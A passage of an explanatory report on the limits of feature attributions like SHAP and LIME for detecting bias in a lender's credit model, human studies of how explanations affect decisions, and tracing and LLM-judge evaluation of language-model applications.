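| Man, long history | 17% | +4 | −3.5 |

The model flags women with short credit histories but not men with equally short ones. Sex decides the outcome for these borrowers, yet its SHAP score is zero for all of them. For a woman with a short history, adding sex first lowers the prediction by 2 points and adding it second raises the prediction by 2 points, so the effects cancel out when SHAP averages them. The 4-point difference between her prediction and that of a man with a short history appears in the scores for credit history instead.

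A dashboard that averaged the sizes of the scores over all borrowers would show 2 points for sex, so the lender would at least know that the model used it. But the direction of the effect would be misleading, because women's average score for sex is −2, which suggests that the model favours them, although they are the only people it flags.

In *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021) warn that an attribution of zero for a protected attribute does not rule out discrimination, because the explainer may have assigned the attribute's influence to a correlated feature. They also point out that some methods for making models fairer deliberately use the protected attribute. A zero may even be a bad sign in such a model.

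### What a high score for postcode means

If the attribute's own score is inconclusive, an engineer can look at the scores of likely proxies. Suppose the lender works in a city with equal numbers of borrowers from groups A and B. In the north of the city, 80% of borrowers belong to group B, and in the south 20% do. A model that uses only postcode predicts a 14% risk of default in the north and 8% in the south. The average is 11%, so postcode's score is +3 percentage points for everyone in the north and −3 for everyone in the south.

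At least two patterns of default could have produced this model.

| | Pattern 1, group A | Pattern 1, group B | Pattern 2, group A | Pattern 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default rate in the north | 14% | 14% | 6% | 16% |
| Default rate in the south | 8% | 8% | 6% | 16% |

In pattern 1, people in the north default more often whichever group they belong to. In pattern 2, address makes no difference to the risk of default, and postcode helps the model only because it indicates a borrower's group. Under pattern 2, a group A borrower in the north has a 6% risk but gets a prediction of 14% because of the neighbours' group membership. The model is the same in both cases, so its attributions are too. To tell the patterns apart, the lender has to compare the default rates of the two groups within each postcode, which requires outcomes and group labels but no attributions.

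Pattern 1 would not prove that the model is fair, either. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) notes advocacy groups' argument that lenders charged minority borrowers more in the past, which made those borrowers more likely to default. A model trained on those defaults would carry that effect into its predictions.

The conditional version of SHAP can give a score to an attribute that the model does not use. For a group B borrower in the north, learning the group raises the expected prediction from 11% to 12.8%, so group scores 0.9 points and postcode 2.1. The group score shows that the predictions are related to group, but it is 0.9 in both patterns, so it cannot distinguish between them. The lender also needs group labels to calculate the score, and with those labels it could simply compare the average predictions, which are 12.8% for group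 B and 9.2% for group A.

Attributions are more useful for finding which features account for a gap like this. Postcode's average score is +1.8 for group B and −1.8 for group A, so it accounts for the whole 3.6-point gap. In a model with more features, the lender can do the same subtraction for each one, and the differences add up to the gap. Pi mentions using SHAP this way to detect hidden links between protected attributes and other features. Weights & Biases, which sells model-development software, demonstrated something similar by colouring each person's SHAP scores by gender. The colours separated clearly for one important feature, which suggested that it encoded gender. The feature was synthetic, though, so the demonstration is weak evidence that the method would find an unsuspected proxy.

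Several features may also form a proxy together. A short credit history and a certain postcode might jointly pick out recent immigrants even if neither does alone. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) concludes that existing explainability tools cannot directly identify such interactions in complex models.

### A test of commercial tools

Blattner and colleagues tested how well real products identify the features behind a disparity between minority applicants and others. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, ran the study with researchers at Stanford. Seven companies, including the monitoring vendors Fiddler and Arthur, applied their tools to credit models trained on records of US consumers from 2009 to 2017, and listed the ten features that contributed most to the disparity. The records did not include race or ethnicity, so the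 researchers inferred them.

Nobody knew the true causes of the disparity, so the researchers checked the lists indirectly. They reweighted the data to give both groups the same distribution of a listed feature, or changed the feature's value in the applicants' favour, and measured how much the disparity shrank. For comparison, they did the same with features chosen at random and with features closely correlated with the listed ones. The features listed by the best tools clearly reduced the disparity more than either comparison set, even on complex models, but other tools did no better than random choice. The weak tools either measured only a feature's correlation with minority status, ignoring how much the model relied on it, or removed features one at a time to see what changed.

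This is good evidence that attributions can provide leads. It also means a lender cannot trust a tool merely because it uses a well-known method. Many of the SHAP-based tools did well, but some did not. FinRegLab thinks differences in implementation and sampling may explain this.

### The impossibility result

A lender may also want to know how the model's output would change if one borrower's details were different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot reliably show this without further assumptions about the model. Their result covers every method that is "complete" and "linear".

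A method is complete if, like SHAP, its scores always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for the background data.

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

Together, the two properties require the score of any feature that the model treats separately to equal the function's value for this borrower minus the function's average over the background data. The score therefore does not show whether the function is rising or falling at that point.

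Suppose a model uses only debt, and half of the borrowers in the background data owe nothing while the other half owe £30,000. The lender wants to explain the prediction for someone who owes £10,000.

| Debt | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 5% | 5% |
| £8,000 | 18% | 22% |
| £10,000 (this borrower) | 20% | 20% |
| £12,000 | 22% | 18% |
| £30,000 | 15% | 15% |

The average over the background data is 10% in both models, so debt gets a score of +10 points in both. But if the borrower pays off £2,000, the predicted risk falls to 18% in Model 1 and rises to 22% in Model 2. The score can also change while the model's predictions for debts near £10,000 stay the same. If Model 1 predicted 45% instead of 15% for people who owe £30,000, the average would be 25% and this borrower's score would become −5.

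Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two ways a model might behave near a borrower, as long as the type of model is flexible enough to include curves made of straight pieces, as neural networks are. They then consider an analyst who uses the scores to choose between two hypotheses, for example that the predicted risk rises with debt or that it falls. Specificity is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of choosing the second when that is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem is:

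specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 50% for each, which already reaches this limit, so no way of interpreting the scores is guaranteed to do better.

The researchers also ran experiments, because a guarantee for the worst case might not matter much if such models were rare in practice. They trained neural networks on five tables of data, one of them about credit approvals, and three sets of images. For each dataset they trained ten networks and examined 20 cases. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to find out whether increasing it raised the output and whether the model was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the answers about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well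 on the images.

The theorem doesn't cover every case. Attributions do recover the behaviour of linear models, including the logistic regressions that many lenders use (if the scores are in log-odds). The theorem also excludes features with only two or three possible values, such as sex, although the table of men and women above shows that SHAP can fail there too. Outside knowledge can rule out some of the troublesome models. If the lender has built its model so that more debt never lowers the predicted risk, Model 2 is impossible, but the lender then already knows the direction of the effect without the score.

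Blattner and colleagues' results are more encouraging. With some of the tools they tested, favourably changing the features the tool picked out for rejected applicants lowered the predicted risk more than changing random or correlated features did. Their models and tests differed from those of Bilodeau and colleagues, so the findings don't contradict each other. A lender still has to find out which result applies to its own model and tool, but Blattner and colleagues' tests show that it can do so without knowing the correct explanation in advance.

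### Disagreement between methods

A lender that runs two explainers on the same model may get different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% of the practitioners they interviewed said they encountered it in their daily work.

In Blattner and colleagues' study, the best tools often agreed on at least five of the ten features behind a disparity, while the weak ones had almost none in common. Much of the disagreement among the good tools disappeared when the researchers grouped related features, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Tools that pick out different features from such a group have identified much the same thing.

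The tools differed far more when the companies had to suggest changes that would get a rejected applicant accepted. On average, two tools' suggestions had no feature in common for 62% of applicants rejected by a logistic regression model and 88% of those rejected by a boosted decision tree model. The researchers did not check whether grouping related features would have reduced these figures. For roughly a third of applicants, a single tool's suggestions included none of the features it had listed as the main reasons for rejection. Some difference is reasonable, since an applicant can't change an old bankruptcy even if it was the main reason for the rejection.

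*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), based on work done at Arthur, treats explanations as "signals" to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking a model. It proposes training models so that explainers disagree less about them. This may reduce confusion among engineers, but agreement does not make an explanation correct. In the earlier example, two implementations of SHAP would both give sex a score of zero for every short-history borrower.

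### Models built to look fair

A developer can design a discriminatory model so that LIME and SHAP produce explanations that don't reveal the discrimination, as Pi and others report from experiments by Slack and colleagues. Presenting an unfair model as fair is called fairwashing. It is possible because an explainer summarises only part of a model's behaviour, and a developer who knows how it does this can keep the discrimination out of the summary.

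The risk that an explanation is deliberately misleading depends on who produced it and for whom. Engineers debugging their own model have no reason to fool themselves, but a lender that buys a model, or an auditor who receives explanations from a lender, has more reason to worry. They can protect themselves by checking the model's recorded decisions about real applicants, because any gap between groups in those decisions will be there whatever the explanations show.

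Some people in the industry share these doubts. Datta, Nissani and colleagues, who all worked at the company Arthur, wrote in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) that explainers "should be useful for diagnosing unfairness, but often are not".

They suggest that companies consider models simple enough to understand without an explainer, which makes fairness problems easier to find and fix. They also question the common belief that such models must be less accurate. FinRegLab describes building them by limiting how many features can interact, for instance to three at a time. It says this makes a model easier to review but may reduce its performance somewhat. In Blattner and colleagues' study, the complex models were both more accurate and less unequal than most of the simple ones, though the simple models also used far fewer features.

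An interpretable model solves the problem of misleading explanations, since anyone with access can read what it does, but it does not solve the proxy problem. The model that predicts 14% in the north and 8% in the south is very simple, yet reading it does not show which pattern of defaults produced its predictions. Amsterdam's welfare model was also fairly easy to inspect, and the city still had to compare error rates to find its bias.

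### Explanations that are worse for some groups

An explainer can also be accurate for most people but not for everyone. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues measured this in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) using fidelity, which is how well an explanation reproduces the predictions of the model it explains. Their four datasets covered income, law students' bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending.

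When the model was a neural network, LIME's fidelity varied between groups. For the worst-served of five racial groups, LIME matched the bar exam model's predictions 21.4 percentage points less often than average. For the income model, the gap between men and women was 20.6 points. The gaps were much smaller on the other two datasets. For logistic regressions, they never exceeded 2.4 points, probably because LIME fits linear models and a logistic regression is already close to linear.

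LIME's simple approximation may fit the larger group better. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a model applied a cut-off of 6 to a minority and 5 to the majority, but LIME estimated a cut-off close to 5 for everyone. However, Balagopalan and colleagues found that the group with the worst explanations was not always a minority. Proxies seem to contribute to the differences between groups. When the researchers reduced the intensive care data to ten features that revealed almost nothing about a patient's sex, the gaps between men and women for two other explainers fell from as much as 2.2 points to 0.6 or less.

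SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, because its scores always add up to the prediction. Gaps appeared when it was limited to fewer features, a limit companies often set to keep explanations short. Perfect fidelity in this sense does not mean that the scores are informative. SHAP reproduces the predictions of both debt models exactly, but its scores do not distinguish between them.

In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that unfair explanations are a separate problem from unfair outcomes. They imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The model approves both, but it penalises one more for debt and rewards the other more for income. They call this procedural bias, and propose as a standard that people who are alike in every relevant respect should get the same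 explanations, whatever their group.

Their strongest argument is that people act on explanations. If one group is told to pay off debts and the other to earn more, the two groups face different demands, even if the model approves the same share of each. But Popoola and Sheppard themselves hold that explanations added after training are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model's reasoning is fair, so a difference in attributions cannot settle whether the model treats the groups differently. A lender could check more directly by raising the debt of both imaginary applicants by the same amount and comparing how much their predicted risks rise.

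### Changing the inputs and watching the decisions

That check follows the advice of Bilodeau and colleagues to define the question precisely and then run the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. For a feature with two values, this takes one extra prediction per person. In the earlier example, the lender would change each borrower's sex and nothing else. The decision would change for the half of borrowers who have a short history, although SHAP gave sex a score of zero for exactly these people.

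A feature with many values needs more predictions. Suppose that the lender wants to know whether the model's output changes by at least 0.01 when one feature moves by up to 0.05, and that the output can never change by more than the feature does. According to the researchers' formula, the chance of detecting the change with *n* randomly chosen values is:

1 − (1 − (2 × 0.01) ÷ 0.05)^*n* = 1 − 0.6^*n*

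Five values give a 92% chance. Testing combinations of features takes much more computation, and testing ten features together would require an estimated 20,000 predictions for a chance of over 90%. A computer can easily do that for one borrower's record in a small model, but repeating it for every customer would take a lot of computing time.

The direct test has the same limitation as SHAP: if race is not an input to the model, changing it in a borrower's file does not change the prediction. The lender can instead change a proxy, by giving a borrower from the north a southern postcode. The prediction then falls from 14% to 8%, which shows how much the model relies on postcode but not whether it should. The lender would also need causal assumptions to decide what else to change, because a borrower of another race might have had a different income and credit history as well as a different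 address. Even a simple change may produce a combination of values that no real borrower has, as in marginal SHAP.

The lender can avoid some of these difficulties by testing populations instead of individuals. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) point to "discrimination stress testing" in a shorter paper with the same title as their full report. Gillis and Spiess proposed this method, which runs a model on simulated or real sets of applicants before anyone uses it. The lender could assemble applicants from both groups with similar incomes and debts and count how many of each the model flags. This requires group labels, but the lender does not have to decide how one person's life would have differed had they belonged to the other group.

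Once the lender finds a gap that it cannot justify, it can try to make the model fairer. In the FinRegLab study, deleting the features with the highest scores and retraining made the models significantly less accurate and hardly any fairer, probably because other features carried much of the same information. Automated searches, which generated many versions of a model and measured the accuracy and disparity of each, found fairer versions that lost less accuracy. Some of these searches trained the model to reduce disparity and errors together, and none needed a list of the features responsible. The lender might still want attributions for the version it chooses, to see whether the model now relies heavily on a feature that it would not want to defend.

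## What people do when they are shown explanations

Even an accurate explanation is useful only if it helps someone make a better decision. Researchers can test this by showing some people a model's predictions with explanations and others the predictions alone. In many of these experiments, people who saw explanations agreed with the model more often but were no better at telling when it was wrong.

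### Who reads explanations at work

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explainability tools, and the vendor Fiddler led those interviews. The rest described how organisations were using explanations. Explanations usually went to engineers checking a model before release and took the form of feature attributions, most often Shapley values. Some loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators also saw explanations, but the people affected by the decisions rarely did. Executives had promoted explainability at some organisations, where it sometimes became a mere formality.

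The organisations had weak ways of judging whether an explanation was good. In one case, loan officers saw feature scores for predictions of repayment, and the scores were judged by whether they added up to the prediction. SHAP scores always do, whether or not they help a loan officer. Many organisations also wanted explanations to match their experts' intuition, which is a poor way to catch a mistake that the experts share with the model. In interviews reported in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), practitioners whose models process text still named judging the quality and effectiveness of explanations as a key challenge.

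### A biased loan model

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment close to the lender's situation. They used about 14,000 real loans from the lending website Prosper to train models to predict whether each borrower would repay on time. The records did not include gender, so the researchers assigned one to each borrower so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. They also assigned each borrower a university, using women's colleges as a proxy for gender. One model used gender and the other used university, and both were biased against women by design.

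Goyal and colleagues recruited 369 people online and kept the 350 who passed their attention checks. Each person judged twenty applicants, in two rounds of ten, after seeing the model's predictions. In each round the model predicted that three of the five men would repay on time, but only two of the five women. It accepted women at 0.67 times the rate for men, which fails the four-fifths rule. The researchers call this ratio "parity".

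The study had six groups of between 45 and 69 people. Three groups saw a chart with each prediction explaining how much each feature had counted for or against the applicant, and three did not. Between the two rounds, the researchers told everyone that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. In each set of three, one group judged applicants with the gender model and two with the university model. One of those two also saw a chart of which universities were associated with women, while the other was told only that models can discriminate through proxies.

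The table shows each change's effect on people's agreement, on a five-point scale, that the model was fair to both genders, and on the parity of their own decisions. A dagger marks the statistically significant effects.

| Change | Gender model: rated fairness | Gender model: parity | University model: rated fairness | University model: parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | −0.89† | −0.13† | +0.11 | −0.10† |
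| Disclosing the bias, without explanations | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Disclosing the bias and the proxy, without explanations | – | – | −0.42† | +0.06 |
| Disclosing the bias, with explanations | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.43† | +0.10† |
| Disclosing the bias and the proxy, with explanations | – | – | −0.66† | +0.16† |
| Explanations and bias disclosure, compared with neither | −1.01† | +0.01 | −0.27† | −0.03 |
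| Explanations and both disclosures, compared with neither | – | – | −0.46† | +0.03 |

Explanations alone helped people see that the gender model was unfair, but not that the university model was. With both models, people who saw explanations made less fair decisions. Their acceptance rate for women was 13 percentage points lower with the gender model and 7 points lower with the university model, while their acceptance rate for men did not change significantly. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise a model's unfair predictions instead of challenging them. The participants' written comments support this. Some people who saw no explanations judged universities by their own ideas of prestige, while some who did see them wrote that applicants from women's colleges had not gone to a good college.

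Explanations also made people's decisions 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate. This is only limited reassurance, because the researchers had built the bias into the outcomes as well as the models, so people who rated women lower were right more often.

Telling people about the bias and the proxy improved their decisions about the university model's applicants, but only when they could also see explanations. Parity rose by 0.16 and the acceptance rate for women rose by 10 points, while accuracy fell by one or two points. Without explanations, the same information changed people's opinion of the model but not their decisions, perhaps because they could not tell which predictions had depended on the college.

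However, people who had both explanations and disclosures made no fairer decisions than people who had neither (last two rows). The disclosures only offset the harm from the explanations. People were fairer than the model alone in every condition, so keeping a person involved helped, but the explanations did not add to that benefit.

The participants were not loan officers. Professionals might be more careful, but they might also have more reason to defer to a tool their employer has bought. Some participants deferred even after the disclosure, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin on bidding for rental housing, in which explanations of a biased model made people's decisions less fair. The effect continued after the researchers removed the predictions and explanations.

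### Overriding a model that seems unfair

When people notice that a model uses gender, they may trust it less, but this does not help them find its mistakes. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. A model gave a recommendation for each biography. It was right about eight, and its other six recommendations followed gender stereotypes, wrongly labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

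A third of the participants saw only the recommendations. Another third also saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten". The rest also saw highlighted words, but theirs indicated gender, such as "husband" or a pronoun. The two sets of highlights came from different models, but both gave the same recommendations for these 14 people, so only the explanations differed.

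Accuracy was about the same in all three groups: 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas, that people who saw gendered words were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the model than those who saw job-related words. But they overrode right and wrong recommendations alike.

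The extra overrides still changed whom the mistakes affected. Without explanations, people labelled 41% of the women professors and 22% of the men professors as teachers, a gap of about 19 percentage points. The gap fell to about 10 points among people who saw gendered words, because they made this mistake less often about women and more often about men. It grew among people who saw job-related words.

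The gendered explanations made decisions fairer by the standard of equal error rates, but they did not help people get more biographies right. The improvement in fairness depended on the direction of the model's mistakes. If a model used gender to correct for bias, someone who overrode it because gender appeared in the explanation could bring the bias back.

People who thought the model least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, while those who thought it fairest overrode 31%. The ratio of good overrides to bad ones was about the same regardless of how fair they thought the model was. A lender could therefore increase its staff's confidence in the model by removing sex as an input, and they would override it less even if its error rates had not become more equal.

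### How the explanation is presented

The style of an explanation affects whether people notice a problem. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, showed 160 people predictions about reoffending from a model trained on the COMPAS records, with race among its features. Each person rated the fairness of six predictions. In two of the six, the defendant's race could decide the prediction, since changing it and nothing else would have reversed the result of the original model. Each person saw one of four kinds of explanation:

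- how heavily the model weighs each feature
- what share of people in each category, such as each age group, had reoffended
- which changes to this defendant's details would reverse the prediction
- what happened in similar past cases

Two of the four kinds of explanation describe the model or its data as a whole, and the other two explain a particular case. People who saw explanations of a particular case distinguished more sharply between predictions that depended on race and those that did not. The most effective kind states that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction, but it was the most effective only among people who already thought it unfair to use race. About a third of participants thought using race was fair or had no firm view. Explanations of the model as a whole also raised confidence among people who already trusted machine learning.

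Each combination of explanation and training data was shown to only about 20 people, and the advantage of the third kind became statistically significant only after Dodge and colleagues accounted for people's prior views. They also measured opinions, not decisions. Still, the result favours adding the direct test from the previous section to a dashboard, since a sentence such as "this customer would keep the full limit if she were a man" is hard to misread. However, the test would miss bias through a proxy.

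In the study by Tong and colleagues, participants accepted differences between groups more readily when they attributed them to task difficulty than when they attributed them to skewed data collection. Two managers could therefore disagree about whether the same chart shows a problem.

### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a model's prediction when it is wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking a prediction against the benefit of getting the answer right, and that over-reliance is not an unavoidable weakness of human thinking. Earlier experiments often used tasks in which checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, to check an explanation of an answer about a passage, a person has to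 read the passage, and could then answer the question without the model.

In five studies, 731 participants had to find the exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to over-reliance. On harder ones, where finding the exit alone took much more effort, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. Over-reliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow or when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

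Another way to make people check is to force them to slow down, for instance by making them wait for the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which this kind of measure reduced over-reliance, but people also rejected more of the AI's correct predictions. They performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations written by a language model helped greatly with one kind of task and not at all with another. In the task where explanations did not help, 27 people had to work out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. They answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the answer and stayed about the same, at 49%, when they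 saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation.

The second task used logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, while people who also saw its explanation got 72.5%, better than the AI alone. The group with explanations accepted 89% of the AI's correct answers, compared with 62.5% in the other group, and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 27.5%. This is the strongest result in favour of explanations among these experiments, although each group had only 20 people and those who saw explanations still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

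The difference probably arises partly because a reader can check a written argument against the wording of an LSAT question, but can't easily check a verbal account of a visual pattern without solving much of the puzzle. Ease of checking cannot be the whole reason, because explanations written by human experts helped much less with the LSAT questions, where accuracy was 55.5%.

A loan application is harder to check than a maze or a logic question. People can work out the answers to those themselves, but they can't be sure from a borrower's file or the feature scores whether that person will repay.

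Explanations are more likely to help staff check a model's inputs than judge its prediction. If an explanation attributes a borrower's high risk to ten months of credit history and the borrower's documents show ten years, a loan officer can find the error in a few seconds.

### Explanations in plain language

Many people find charts of feature scores hard to read, so one improvement is to have a language model put the scores into words. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier study by Martens and colleagues, who did this with SHAP scores. In 93% of cases, general users found the written version more convincing than the scores alone. Their understanding of the model's reasoning also tended to improve greatly, but this did not affect whether they agreed with its decisions.

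Marusich and colleagues then tested whether written explanations lead to better decisions. They asked 320 people to use a table of facts about a person to predict either whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, the researchers told people whether they had been right, which should have made it easier to learn when to trust the model than it would be for a real loan officer, who might wait a year to find out.

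None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy. People who saw the neutral explanation followed the model more often than those who saw only the prediction, and much of the increase came from cases where the model was wrong. The extremely persuasive version did not increase agreement as much, perhaps because people found it unconvincing, but it slowed their decisions.

GPT-4o is now an old model, but Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and do not expect a substantially different result. Their finding also agrees with a 2022 meta-analysis they cite, in which Schemmer and colleagues examined older kinds of explanation. It found that adding explanations to an AI's prediction often did not improve people's decisions.

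### Dashboards for non-technical staff

A product manager who sees a dashboard's ranked list of features will probably object if sex is near the top, but may see nothing wrong with postcode. The list may also make the manager more willing to accept the model's decisions.

If the lender gives such a list to its staff, the same screen should show what the lender knows about bias, including the error rates for each group and the features that act as proxies. The warning should appear next to the feature each time, not only in training, because some participants in the study by Goyal and colleagues struggled to remember which universities were women's colleges just minutes after seeing the chart.

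The lender can also test whether its explanations help. It could take 100 past loans with known outcomes, choosing them so that the model was wrong about 40, and ask two similar groups of staff to decide each case, one with explanations and one without. The results might look like this, for the average member of each group:

| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, out of 60 correct predictions | 45 | 51 |
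| Accepted, out of 40 wrong predictions | 20 | 26 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 65 | 65 |

Staff with explanations accepted 77 predictions instead of 65. They accepted six more correct predictions and six more wrong ones, so the number of correct decisions did not change. A vendor could still truthfully report that explanations had increased adoption. The lender should also count mistakes separately for each group of borrowers, because the biographies experiment shows that explanations can shift errors from one group to another while accuracy stays the same.

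A survey of whether staff liked the dashboard could give the wrong answer, though it would be cheaper. People can become more confident without becoming more accurate, and they may dislike the measures that help them most.

### Alerts that nobody has to answer

The argument about effort and reward also applies to monitoring alerts, although none of these experiments involved them. Suppose a product manager at the lender gets an alert that the false positive rate has risen among borrowers with short credit histories. To investigate, the manager has to find the records, ask an engineer for help and perhaps delay other work. Ignoring the alert takes no effort and has no consequences for the manager if no one asks about it later.

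The lender can reduce the effort by putting the evidence in the alert: the size of the segment, its error rate before and after, and a link to some of the affected records. The data scientists Bhatt and colleagues interviewed wanted something like this for drift. One organisation could already measure how much each feature had drifted, but wanted to compare that with the feature's effect on the model.

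Someone also needs a reason to act on an alert. An organization could name one person to answer each serious alert by a fixed date, and record the answer even if nothing needs to change. That person needs the authority to change the threshold or suspend the model, or a quick way to reach someone who has it. The official in charge of Amsterdam's welfare pilot had that authority and used it to stop the pilot.

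## Traces of language-model applications and the reasons models state

The lender's default model takes four features and returns one number. A language model takes any text and returns text, so it has no short list of features to score, and often there is no outcome to compare its answer with. For these models, monitoring vendors went back to the older kind of tracing, which records the steps taken on one request.

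An application trace describes one case in detail and doesn't need an outcome, whereas performance tracing compares many cases. An application trace can show that an assistant read the wrong document about one person. To find out whether the assistant does worse for some kinds of people, a company still has to score many traces and compare groups.

### A trace of one job application

Suppose the lender receives 10,000 job applications a year, and an assistant built on a language model recommends whom to interview. For one person who applied to be a loan officer, the trace might contain these steps:

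| Step | Contents of the record |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The instruction to judge the application against the job's requirements, and the application itself, with the applicant's name and an 18-month career break |
| Retrieval | A search of the lender's files, which found this year's job description and last year's |
| Tool call | The employment dates that the model sent to a calculator, and the result, 19 months of lending experience |
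| Stated reasoning | "The role requires 24 months of lending experience. The applicant has 19." |
| Output | "Do not invite" |

A recruiter who saw only the output would have no reason to doubt it, but the 24-month requirement comes from last year's job description, and this year's requires only 12 months of experience. Someone who opens the trace can find the mistake in a minute and remove the old document from the files. If the model had sent the calculator a wrong date, the record of the tool call would contain that date, and the lender would have to change the assistant's instructions rather than its files.

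Engineers call the record of each step a span. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, has defined what a span should contain when a program calls a language model. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only two fields in every such span, the type of operation and the provider. It recommends others, including the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the model read and wrote, why it stopped, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much its answers vary. Separate fields record the model the program asked for and the model that answered, so the lender can tell if a provider has substituted another version.

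Software that follows the conventions records the text of the instructions, input and answer only if someone turns this on, and OpenTelemetry warns that the messages are likely to contain personal data. With the default settings, the lender might learn from the span that a certain model had processed 1,800 tokens and generated 250, but not that the input included last year's job description. A lender that turns on text recording will be storing people's addresses and career histories, so it has to decide who may read the traces and when to delete them. The software may also let the lender shorten long messages, which saves space but may cut out the relevant passage.

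These formats are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists what each version added: a record of evaluations in version 1.38, a span for document retrieval in 1.40, and reasoning tokens in 1.41. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still had the status "Development". The main alternative is Arize's OpenInference. Arthur's *Best Practices for Building Agents Recap* describes it as designed from the start for language models and agents, with full prompts and answers, retrieval steps and tool calls. A lender that keeps traces as evidence should note the format and version of each one, because a missing retrieval record might otherwise look like proof that the assistant retrieved nothing.

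### Scoring answers without a right answer

When a loan ends, the lender learns whether its default model's prediction was correct, but it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Similarly, an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Other tasks, such as summarising a phone call, have no single right answer. Companies therefore rely on users, human reviewers or another model to assess the output.

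User feedback is easy to collect and useful for finding faults. In a customer review of Arize AI's software on Amazon's AWS Marketplace, a developer named Attila Kovacs wrote of caring mostly about negative feedback. By Kovacs's account, reviewing about ten such conversations by hand would take two to five hours, but takes 10 to 20 minutes with a coding assistant that can read the traces. Complaints can't be used to estimate an error rate, however, because the people who complain are not a random sample. In job screening, applicants have the most reason to complain but never see the screening assistant's recommendation.

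Reviewers can estimate the error rate by reading a random sample. If they read 200 traces and judge 12 recommendations bad, the best estimate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.5% to 10%. At least two people should read each trace independently, since experienced recruiters may disagree about the same applicant.

A second language model, usually called a judge, can evaluate every trace. It receives the application, the recommendation and a set of criteria, and returns a score or a label such as "unsupported". Arize AI advertises judges that run continuously on live traffic, along with queues for human review, but gives no error rates for the judges. A general error rate would be of limited use to the lender, because a judge that reliably detects wrong dates may be poor at detecting unfair reasons.

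Suppose that reviewers would consider 100 of 1,000 recommendations bad. The judge catches 80 of these but also objects to 90 of the 900 good ones. The dashboard will report that 17% of recommendations are bad, when the true figure is 10%, and more than half of the judge's objections will be mistaken. If the lender knows how often the judge makes each kind of error, it can correct the total:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (0.17 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10

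To estimate the two error rates, the lender needs people and the judge to score the same traces. A random sample of 200 would contain only about 20 bad recommendations. If the judge flagged 16 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, so the lender may need a larger sample than it expected.

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every group. Suppose 10% of the assistant's recommendations are bad for all applicants, but the judge wrongly flags 20% of the good ones for non-native English speakers and 10% for everyone else. The dashboard would show error rates of 26% for non-native speakers and 17% for the others, and the difference would come entirely from the judge.

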